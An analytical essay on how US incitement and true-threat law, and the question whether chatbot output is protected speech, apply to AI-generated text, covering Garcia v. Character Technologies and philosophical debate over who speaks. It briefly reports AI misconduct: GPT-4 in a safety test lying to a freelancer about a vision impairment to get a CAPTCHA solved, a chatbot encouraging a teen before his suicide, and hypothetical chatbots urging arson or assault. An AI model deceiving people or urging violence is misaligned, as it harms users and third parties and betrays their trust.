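# Applying Incitement and True-Threat Law to AI Output That No One Intended

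## What incitement and threat law asks about a speaker

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects most speech, including much speech in favor of violence, but American governments may punish incitement and true threats. Incitement means urging people toward a crime that they are likely to commit at once. A true threat is a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. For both, a court considers the words and their setting, and then the speaker's state of mind. Someone whose words set off a riot or terrified a neighbor has committed neither offense if they had no idea that the words might do so.

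Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not fit this scheme well. A model can produce a paragraph that urges its user to burn down a warehouse, or a message that frightens a named woman, without any person intending those words or even knowing of them. The law a judge would apply grew out of disputes about people: a Ku Klux Klan leader, an antiwar demonstrator, a teenager facing the draft, and a man who would not stop writing to a singer. Judging whether a model's output, or the company behind it, meets the law's requirements depends on knowing what courts required of those people.

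### Incitement

The incitement test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally. In the film, hooded figures, some armed, burn a cross, and the leader tells them that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continue to suppress white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." Ohio prosecuted him under a 1919 statute against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform. He received a $1,000 fine and a sentence of one to ten years.

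The Supreme Court reversed. In 1927 it had upheld a very similar California law, reasoning that advocating violent political change is dangerous enough in itself for a state to outlaw. It now overruled that decision and held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to produce it. A prosecutor must therefore prove that the speech was aimed at lawless action, that the action was to follow immediately, and that it was likely to happen. Teaching that violence is morally right, or even necessary, remains lawful; the justices contrasted it with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action."

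*Brandenburg* shows little about how much proof each element requires, because the Court struck down the whole statute for punishing mere advocacy and did not apply the elements to the Klan leader's speech. Later cases provide that detail.

In May 1970, a sheriff and his deputies were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing beside the street, said loudly that "we'll take the fucking street later," or possibly "again." The sheriff arrested him, and the Indiana courts found that he had intended to provoke further lawlessness and was likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the state's case on every element. It wrote that Hess was at worst advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time," which is not imminent. Because witnesses had testified that he spoke no louder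 than the people around him and addressed nobody in particular, the Court concluded that he was not, in the normal sense, advocating anything. It also found no evidence that he "intended" his words to produce imminent disorder, or that they were likely to.

The phrase "directed to" in *Brandenburg* could have described only the meaning of the words, since a sentence can plainly call for a riot no matter who says it. In *Hess*, the Court used the word "intended," which made the test depend on the speaker's intent.

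Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that a loud remark about retaking the street, made to a crowd that police had just pushed off it, could be an exhortation, and that "later" might mean quite soon. He had a point about the evidence, since the outcome depended on a tone of voice, the absence of a clear addressee and the word "later", and the majority drew every inference from them in the speaker's favor.

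The U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) applied the test to much rougher words, in a suit for damages instead of a prosecution. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966, and the merchants sued for seven years of lost business. Charles Evers, who was the only paid representative in the state for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had spoken of breaking the necks of people who defied the boycott and told them that the sheriff could not sleep with them at night. The Court acknowledged that in such a passionate atmosphere, listeners might have heard an invitation to violence, or at least an attempt to frighten them. It still held that the First Amendment protected the speeches, which were mostly a plea for unity. With one possible exception, the recorded violence of 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech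 that April, and the trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speeches. The Court said that if violence had followed the strong language, there would have been "a substantial question" about his liability.

According to the opinion, Evers could have owed damages for other people's acts if he had authorized, directed or ratified particular wrongful acts, if his speeches were likely to incite lawless action that then followed within a reasonable period, or if the speeches were evidence that he had given specific violent instructions elsewhere. Oddly, the incitement ground mentions likelihood but not intent. The omission is weak evidence that intent is unnecessary, because the same passage quotes the *Brandenburg* test in full and the Court has since cited *Claiborne* as requiring intent.

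The NAACP was not liable either. An organization is liable for what its agents do within their actual or apparent authority, and for conduct that it knows of and specifically ratifies. The trial judge had held the NAACP liable because it never repudiated Evers, but the Court refused to treat that silence as ratification.

### True threats

In 1966, an 18-year-old at a rally by the Washington Monument told a small discussion group that he would not report for his army physical. He added that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted "in my sights" was President Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the President. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered an acquittal because of the context of his words, without deciding what state of mind the statute required. He had spoken in a political debate, his statement depended on an event that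 he vowed would never happen, and he and his listeners had laughed. The justices called the statement political hyperbole, not a true "threat," and "true threat" became the name of the legal category.

The fuller definition comes from *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about burning crosses. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Virginia v. Black* quotes Justice O'Connor's description of true threats as statements by which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that a ban on true threats protects people from fear, from the disruption that fear causes, and from the chance that the violence will happen. Virginia could therefore outlaw cross burning done to intimidate.

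But the judge at the trial of Barry Black, who had led a Klan rally, told the jury that it could infer the necessary intent from the burning cross by itself, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted. The Court overturned Black's conviction and sent the case of two other men back to the state court. Teaching American History's *Virginia v. Black* explains that the statute failed to distinguish between different manners of cross burning. Despite the act's ugly history, burning a cross does not by itself prove what the person intended.

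In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man had posted violent verses on Facebook about his estranged wife and others. A jury convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would take the posts as threats. The Court reversed because it read the federal threats statute to require more than negligence, and it did not decide the constitutional question. It also said that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on the author's mental state. A message can therefore be a threat even if its sender never meant it as one, and the sender's guilt is a separate question, though O'Connor's definition had combined the two.

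The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the constitutional question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She repeatedly blocked him, but he opened new accounts. Some messages were banal, but others suggested that he was watching her, and one said, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. Colorado prosecuted him based solely on the messages, under an objective standard, which required the state to show only that a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Court held that the state must also prove that the defendant had some understanding of the threatening nature of his words, and that recklessness is enough to meet this requirement.

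In her majority opinion in Counterman, Justice Kagan accepts that a threat does its damage whatever the sender was thinking. She still requires the state to prove a guilty mind, because other speakers might otherwise hold back lawful speech. They may be unsure which side of the line a sentence falls on, fear that a court will get it wrong, or dread the legal bills. Requiring this proof gives honest speakers less to fear from a mistake, but it also means that some real threats go unpunished because nobody can prove what the defendant thought. Kagan gave the same reason for the intent requirement in incitement, where harm can arise "even when a clueless speaker fails to grasp" the nature of his words, and for the comparable rules on obscenity and on libel of public figures.

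Criminal law has four levels of culpable mental state. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman* gives an example that illustrates them, in which a high school student sends another student violent song lyrics. The sender acts with purpose if they want the classmate to take the lyrics as a threat, and with knowledge if they don't want this but are practically certain it will happen. The sender is reckless if they realize the lyrics may well come across as a threat and send them anyway without a good reason. The sender is negligent if the possibility never occurs to them but would have occurred to a sensible person. Negligence is the same as the objective standard, and after *Counterman* it cannot support a conviction for a threat. Recklessness can, but it requires that the sender was actually aware of the risk.

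The majority could have required purpose or knowledge instead of recklessness. It declined because each stricter standard makes prosecution harder and, the majority presumed, adds less protection for lawful speech than the one before, and because a reckless speaker consciously accepts a substantial risk of serious harm to someone. Courts had also used recklessness in libel cases for more than half a century, with few complaints that the standard was too low.

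In the majority's view, incitement needs a stricter intent requirement than threats because calls to riot can be hard to distinguish from political protest. The Court had failed to protect such protest during and after the First World War, when it upheld convictions for antidraft pamphlets and for a speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs. A strong intent requirement was one way to keep that from happening again. The speech that borders on threats mostly has less political value. The Court was still a little vague about the requirement for incitement, describing it as specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge."

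Justices on both sides of the majority objected to the recklessness standard, which was a compromise. Sotomayor accepted it for stalking cases like this one, where a man pesters a woman for years. But she argued that threatening someone has traditionally been understood as an intentional act, and that a lower standard would fall hardest on people whose way of talking is unfamiliar to jurors. Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have kept the objective standard. According to the Federalist Society's summary, she argued that this standard governs nearly every other category of unprotected speech. She relied partly on fighting words, meaning insults likely to provoke a brawl, and on false advertising. The majority answered that the Court had not upheld a fighting-words conviction in 80 years, and that commercial speech is less easily deterred. The ruling's practical effect is also disputed. Smolla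 (2023) reported fears that it will let stalkers and harassers escape both prosecution and civil suits.

Set side by side, the tests differ in nearly every respect.

| | Incitement | True threat |
|---|---|---|
| What the words do | Advocate force or lawbreaking | Convey seriously that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence |
| To whom | Listeners who might act; a remark to nobody in particular fails | Against a particular person or group, who need not be the audience |
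| Mental state | Intent, presumably purpose or knowledge | At least recklessness about how others will take the words |
| Timing | Lawless action must be imminent | No requirement |
| Probability | Lawless action must be likely | No need to show that violence is likely or that the speaker plans it |
| Harm | What the listeners go on to do | Fear and the disruption it causes, besides the risk of violence |

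Incitement and threats can overlap. Georgetown Law's *True Threats Guidance* (2024) cites *United States v. Wheeler*, in which a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld a defendant's threat conviction for posts encouraging his supposed religious followers to attack police. The posts were incitement on their face, but the court treated them as a threat because readers could reasonably think the followers were subject to the defendant's will.

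### How a model's output comes about

Several parties contribute to an AI output, some more directly than others. The developer, the company that trains the model, uses an enormous body of text to adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts well how a passage will continue. Further training rewards some kinds of answers and penalizes others. A deployer, often another company, builds the model into a product and writes standing instructions for it, such as to play a character or stick to tax questions. The user types a prompt. The model uses the instructions, the prompt and the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt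 can produce a harmless answer one time and a vicious one another time.

Suppose a chatbot tells an angry user to set fire to his employer's warehouse tonight. A judge could find most of the elements of incitement in the transcript and the surrounding facts. The words advocate a crime, are addressed to a particular person (unlike those in Hess v. Indiana), and call for the crime to happen soon. Evidence about the user would bear on how likely he was to do it. But no one obviously had the required mental state. The sampling procedure that produced the words is arithmetic. The developer knew at most that a small share of many millions of answers would turn out badly, and did not know of this one. The deployer's instructions never mentioned arson. The user read the words but did not write them, and may have asked for something quite different.

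These questions do not arise when a person wanted the result. If the user requested the paragraph to post it to a mob, or the deployer told the model to stir people up, a court can judge that person's purpose under ordinary law.

The recklessness standard for threats seems easier to meet than incitement's intent requirement, since it requires only awareness of a risk, and a developer that has read its own safety tests is surely aware of one. But the state must also prove that the defendant knew what the communication contained, a point on which everyone in *Counterman* agreed, according to a footnote in the opinion. A person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that there is a threatening letter inside is not liable. A developer is in much the same position toward any single output, and would be even under the objective standard that Colorado defended. Those who propose substitutes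 for intent need to address whether knowing the risk across millions of conversations can make up for not knowing the one message. The content of a threat raises another problem, because "I will find you" conveys that a speaker means to do violence, and it is hard to say who the "I" would be when a chatbot produces the sentence.

The argument from self-censorship also works differently for a model, because the developer is the one with legal bills to fear. The developer can respond by training the model to refuse anything that comes near the legal line. If the model's output counts as speech at all, the loss then falls on users who asked to read something lawful.

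## Deciding whether a model's output is speech

Incitement and true threats are exceptions to First Amendment protection, so a judge needs the tests for them only if the First Amendment would otherwise cover the words. Before asking whether a chatbot's call to burn down a warehouse was intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, the judge has to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech in the constitutional sense.

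If the output is speech, a prosecutor or an injured person generally has to fit it into an exception to First Amendment protection, and a law restricting it may have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test courts apply to statutes. If it isn't speech, the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products apply, and those mostly don't depend on intent. Character Technologies, a chatbot company sued by a bereaved mother in 2024, built its defense on this difference. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company argued that its chatbots' words belonged to no unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity, and that this alone required the judge to dismiss every claim.

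Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, points out that whatever lacks protection when a person produces it also lacks protection when an AI does. His examples include bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation and false advertising. This principle works well for false advertising, which depends mostly on the content of the claim, but badly for incitement and threats, which lose protection partly because of the speaker's mental state. Sunstein recognizes this difficulty when he asks what would happen if an AI generated unprotected speech on its own, and answers that "offhand it is not clear what that statement means."

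### The case for protection

People who think the First Amendment covers AI output rely on the developer's right to speak, the user's right to speak, or the user's right to receive what the model produces. These rights have different legal support, and an argument for one often doesn't help establish the others.

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, reviews the scholarship on the developer's right, then rejects that right. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), suggest that in many common cases the output is the speech of the model's creators. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued in 2019 that the distance between a programmer and a bot's words should not reduce the protection those words receive.

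Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases the developer's speech right on editing. The Supreme Court has long treated selecting and arranging other people's material as speech, whether by a newspaper or by parade organizers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it extended the idea to social media feeds, in a passage that was not strictly necessary to the result. A developer also selects when it picks the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the model should refuse. Barthold's example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, which then changed the system. That is good evidence that Google controlled the output, but weaker evidence that it was expressing something, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes.

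Two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describe how developers shape a model's output in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Developers hire people to grade draft answers against the company's criteria, and they write long specifications of what a model should and should not say. The groups compare this with ELIZA, an early chatbot whose author, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote its rules by hand. It responded to "my mother" with a question about other family members, and to "my father" with a question about the father. Weizenbaum could not have predicted every sentence, because ELIZA often repeated its users' words, but he plainly helped shape all of them.

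These choices concern the model's output in general, not any particular sentence. A developer that trains its model to refuse bomb recipes has made a choice about expression, but the model produced the call to burn down the warehouse despite choices like that. Barthold replies that nobody has to control every detail. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and the organizers in *Hurley*, a 1995 case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, had protection even though they let nearly anyone march. Barthold considers it enough that a person made a choice somewhere along the chain and that the end product is expressive. But Pollock looked at the canvas before he showed it to anyone, and each group in the parade included people who meant what was on their banner. When a model generates a sentence for one user, no person reviews it first or means what it says.

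The argument from the user's right to speak is stronger when the user has something to say. CDT and EFF argue that if someone asks a chatbot for a poem about trees or a polite email to a noisy neighbor, the result is mainly that person's expression and the chatbot is a tool. Few people would disagree about the email, but many prompts are questions, and a person who asks a question isn't trying to express the answer. The two groups try to extend their argument to such cases with the example of a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot, to his astonishment, to produce text about its secret destructive desires. They conclude that the output reflected his own wish to create speech with that meaning, though he had not noticed giving the instruction. This goes too far, because by the same reasoning an employee who complains to a chatbot about his boss could turn out to have expressed a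 call for arson that he never thought of.

The remaining argument rests on the right to receive information, which doesn't require that anyone intended to communicate it. Its main authority is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont challenged the requirement over his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck it down because it limited the addressee's own First Amendment rights. In 1976 the Court relied on similar reasoning to protect pharmacists' advertisements of drug prices, which consumers had an interest in seeing.

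Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, applies this to a patient asking about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her legal rights. If the government blocks the answers, both lose information they sought, and the loss is the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Lyons adds that the threshold for protection is low. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games qualify because they communicate ideas, partly through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Lower courts have extended protection to computer code.

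A human being wrote the *Peking Review*, however, and Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing someone's right to speak. He answers that for every such line there is another that treats hearing as valuable in itself. Such lines exist, but several of his best examples come from a dissent, a concurrence and opinions that no majority joined. Sunstein thinks that listeners' rights should prevent the government from imposing its viewpoint on AI, but he still lists as unanswered the question of whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI. The right to receive is the best argument for protection, but no Supreme Court decision has applied it to words without a human author.

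### The case against

Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech because protected speech requires a communication from someone with First Amendment rights, and no one involved meets both conditions. The model has no such rights, because current law gives them only to human beings within the country's legal and territorial reach. The developer is not communicating, because a general model is designed to be able to produce almost anything, including opinions its makers would reject. A chatbot asked for its favorite number could give infinitely many answers, and its developers would agree with hardly any of them. They also can't write the model's parameters by hand or predict its reply to a new prompt. The user isn't communicating either, because they asked for something new. The company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the output isn't the company's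 protected speech if none of those people communicated anything.

Salib's argument is weakest where somebody did steer the output. CDT and EFF cite a chatbot from Elon Musk's X that brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated prompts. They say it did so because programmers had told it to emphasize that message. Salib allows for narrow exceptions, and this should be one of them. The exception would do little to weaken his argument in the warehouse case, since nobody steered the model toward the warehouse.

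*Lamont* is a harder problem for Salib. He gives output some protection, comparing it to the speech of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have an interest in hearing. He also treats models as tools that help people speak. Restrictions on listening and on tools face more lenient tests, such as intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to further an important government interest by means substantially related to it. Yet Lamont's magazine was the speech of foreigners abroad, and the Court would not let the government make him return a postcard to receive it. If the listener's interest was strong enough to invalidate so small a burden, it is hard to call it weak. Salib could best reply that the statute in *Lamont* singled out political propaganda, and that a law against supplying instructions for a nerve agent has a very different purpose.

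Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a system that only predicts likely words has no communicative intent, and that without such intent its output is not speech. Without speech there can be no constitutional listener, so they conclude that users have at most a weak right to receive the output. They apply this argument to foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. They accept that protection becomes more plausible as a developer directs a model toward a particular output, but they say a minor filter would not be enough.

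Atkinson and his colleagues also address the objection that courts have protected computer code. In *Junger v. Daley*, a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is expressive because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. They accept this but note that models are not made of code. Even for code, the court in *Junger* applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the export rules targeted what the software did.

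Lyons thinks it is backward to require intent. Courts protect flag burning and the wearing of armbands when these acts convey a message, so he finds it strange to exclude actual words that answer a question. He also observes that courts have never required human authorship. Atkinson and colleagues observe that no binding American decision has protected anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. In 1983 a federal appeals court declined to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie, a cat said to talk, because Blackie was not a person. Both observations are accurate, but neither proves much, because until a few years ago almost every fluent paragraph had a writer and courts had no reason to consider the words apart from the writer.

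The absence of a speaker does not by itself show that readers have no free-speech interest in a model's output. Atkinson and colleagues argue that protecting output would not advance the purposes of free speech, which they identify as a marketplace of ideas, self-government and self-expression. They are persuasive about self-expression, since a model has no self to express. But a tenant who learns from a chatbot how to contest an eviction is better informed, and the other two purposes depend largely on an informed public. The lack of intent therefore weakens the developer's free-speech claim much more than the reader's.

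### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first American judge to face these arguments, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true.

In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. He became attached to a chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In February 2024 he asked the chatbot what it would say if he could come home right then. It answered, "please do my sweet king." He died by suicide shortly afterward.

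His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later licensed the technology. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices. Incitement law would have fit poorly, because suicide is not a crime and the chatbot's last line was, on its face, affectionate.

The company answered that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. It cited earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference." Garcia responded that predictive text is not speech and that, even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect outputs this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

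Conway ruled on May 21, 2025. She first asked whether the company could invoke its users' right to receive the output. People usually can't assert someone else's rights in court, but judges have made exceptions for sellers, such as a beer vendor who challenged a law against selling to young men. A lecturer who had given a contraceptive to an unmarried student was also allowed to defend the rights of unmarried people. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position and let it argue on its users' behalf.

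The company then had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway replied that the company had not explained how the chatbots resemble those things, which is what matters. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Garcia also wanted the court to require an intent to express something, and the company objected that this requirement belongs to the test for conduct such as flag burning. Conway agreed that the requirement came from that test, but concluded that ordinary speech has to be expressive too.

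To decide whether the output was expressive, Conway turned to Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and the AI determines what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that AI's decisions than a human editor's, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage."

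That is less than a ruling that the output is not speech, although many people read it as one. The Courthouse News headline *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstates the decision, as did one of Garcia's lawyers, who called it the first ruling that AI chat is not speech. The company's spokesperson was closer to the text in saying that the court was not yet ready to rule on all of the company's arguments. Some accounts err in the other direction. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press report, says Conway found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech," but Conway called the right "purported" and held only that the company could argue for it.

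Barthold objects that Barrett was only asking questions. Those questions were also about removing other people's posts, which is different from composing new text. Barthold's more serious objection is that Conway ignored the value of information to the person who receives it. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, then tested that right by looking for a human choice on the sending side. If the right in *Lamont* belongs to the reader, the absence of such a choice shouldn't decide the matter unless there can be no listener without a speaker, which Conway did not argue.

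The judge dismissed only one claim in the suit, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the product liability claim proceed to the extent that it arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

A company that loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal, so Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, arguing in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. CDT and EFF also filed a brief in support, which disagreed with Conway's reasoning but took no position on who should win.

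Garcia, who is a lawyer, took the argument to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI products. She said that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. The comparison has great moral force, but it brings back the legal problem, because in the adult's case a prosecutor could point to a person who knew what he was writing and to whom.

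In January 2026, the parties announced a settlement on confidential terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it doesn't bind other courts because it is a preliminary ruling by a trial judge.

Later cases have approached the question without settling it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. He regarded a personalized feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests and not as free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the result, under which blocking a post counts as speech but recommending one doesn't. The ruling doesn't directly cover chatbots, because a feed arranges what other people wrote. A judge could still apply the same reasoning to them, since a chatbot's answers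 also depend heavily on what its user types.

In Minnesota, Musk's company xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people, calling it a content-based restriction on speech. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026), leaving xAI's speech claim undecided.

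The incitement case to watch is a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

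### What follows from each answer

Suppose a model produces two outputs. One tells an angry employee to burn down his employer's warehouse tonight, and he does. The other is a speech for a novel, in which a striking mill worker argues that burning the mill would be just. Under *Brandenburg*, the novelist could write that speech herself without legal risk.

Suppose first that output is speech. The novel is then safe. But if the warehouse owner sues, the developer can argue that the paragraph is protected unless it is incitement, that incitement requires intent, and that nobody had that intent. If that argument succeeds, the owner loses, though he might have won against a coworker who wrote the same words and meant them. This problem is smaller for threats, because recklessness is enough, but a plaintiff must still show that a person was reckless.

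The Supreme Court requires a guilty mind so that honest speakers won't be afraid to talk. That requirement can seem strange for AI output, which may have no speaker to frighten, but Barthold finds a reason to keep it in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted for having an obscene book in his shop. The book itself had no protection, but the Court struck down the ordinance because a bookseller who answers for every book on his shelves will stock fewer books, and the public will have less to read. Likewise, if a developer had to answer for every sentence its model produced, the model might turn away the novelist. The analogy has limits, since a bookseller doesn't manufacture the books and a developer can retrain a model that keeps producing dangerous text. But it shows that the law's concern with mental state protects readers as well as speakers.

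If output is not speech, the warehouse owner can sue for negligence without proving that anyone wanted the fire. A court would hear his claim under negligence law, though he may still lose. OpenAI's arguments in the Florida State case, that it could not foresee the crime and owed no duty, are ordinary defenses that have nothing to do with the First Amendment.

The novelist is worse off, because a legislature could forbid chatbots to write her striker's speech or anything else it disliked. Barthold warns that the government could also dictate what models must say. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a critic who imagines a law requiring chatbots to recognize only two genders. Sunstein describes draft Chinese rules from 2023 that required AI companies to reflect "socialist core values" and banned negative statements about the country's leaders.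 He considers such rules unimaginable in the United States. Barthold is more worried and points to a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which may be lawful because it covers only the models the government uses. If users have no right to receive output, as Atkinson and colleagues come close to saying, a court would have little basis to strike down a similar order that applied to everyone.

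Salib's middle position works better for this pair of cases than either extreme. Preventing arson tonight is an important interest, and liability for the warehouse paragraph serves it directly, while a ban on fiction about strikers would be hard to justify even under a lenient test. However, judges would have to weigh danger against the value of reading, with less guidance than *Brandenburg*'s fixed requirements provide.

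## Deciding who, if anyone, is the speaker

The tests for incitement and threats both depend on somebody's state of mind, so a court that treats a chatbot's output as speech still has to identify the speaker. Suppose one company trained a model, and another built a companion app that instructs the model to play Rook, a loyal friend who always takes the user's side. A user has complained to Rook for weeks about the man next door. One evening he types that the neighbor's music is on again and asks what to do. The reply is an instruction to go over there tonight and hurt the man.

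The model, the developer, the deployer and the user all contribute to an AI reply, but none of them says it in the way the Klan leader in *Brandenburg* gave his speech. *Of Slop and Swarms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, observes that generative AI leaves First Amendment doctrine with no clear account of "who, if anyone, is speaking."

### The model

The model contributed the words, while everyone else contributed something more general. Philosophers still dispute whether it knew what it was doing, mostly in debates about assertion, the act of stating that something is so.

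In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that people should take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. Developers tune models to give informative answers, so informing people is arguably part of the output's purpose. Unlike recorded announcements, chatbots also switch between what look like questions, warnings and pretense, and they will often defend a claim when a user challenges it, or withdraw it when the user shows that it is wrong.

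Williams and Bayne also think the objections are weighty. A chatbot may not understand its sentences, have beliefs or intentions, or be able to reason about what its reader thinks. The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn raise the objection closest to a lawyer's concerns. They hold that only something that others can sanction can assert. They imagine a thermometer with a complaint button that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing its credibility isn't bad for it, and they think the same is true of current chatbots. Criminal punishment has a similar limit, because a fine or prison sentence only works on someone with something to lose.

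There is some evidence that language models can have something like intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had access to a site for hiring freelancers. It asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In a reasoning log that the testers had prompted it to keep, GPT-4 wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. That looks like a plan to deceive the worker, though it is one anecdote and the overall goal came from the testers' prompt.

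*Assertion and Belief* (2026), a more systematic experiment, tested 12 models using Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The models followed this norm when producing sentences. They also mostly recognized that other people's Moorean sentences were odd, but their reasoning traces suggested that they were recalling a rule rather than thinking about the speaker. So a model can behave like a competent speaker without relying on the understanding that normally explains such behavior. The experiment did not cover threats or urging.

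Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters," a little like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. This may well be right, but it doesn't help a judge much. Criminal courts don't try toddlers, and they have to find a defendant either guilty or not guilty.

### The developer and the deployer

The developer supplied the model's parameters and whatever training was supposed to stop replies like this one. It knew that some replies would go wrong, but it had never heard of this user or his neighbor. The deployer was more directly involved in the message. It invented Rook and wrote the instruction to take the user's side, which probably made the model more likely to agree with an angry man. It also stored the conversation, but no employee had read it unless the deployer was monitoring the chats.

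One way to attribute the reply to either company is to treat the model as a proxy. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to a 2013 paper by Nickel, who pictures a father sending his 8-year-old daughter to the store for flour. The request she makes there is his. For machines, Nickel places the ultimate responsibility "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all." Salib also compares a model to a child, but argues that a model's output no more communicates its creators' thoughts than a child's speech expresses her parents'. The comparisons are compatible because the father in Nickel's example gave his daughter an errand, while the parents in Salib's did not. No one at either company instructed Rook to tell the user to hurt somebody.

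Some deployers have AI systems act on their behalf. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. Those fines are plausibly the department's own acts. By contrast, a company that tells users its AI companions' lines are invented has come close to disavowing those lines.

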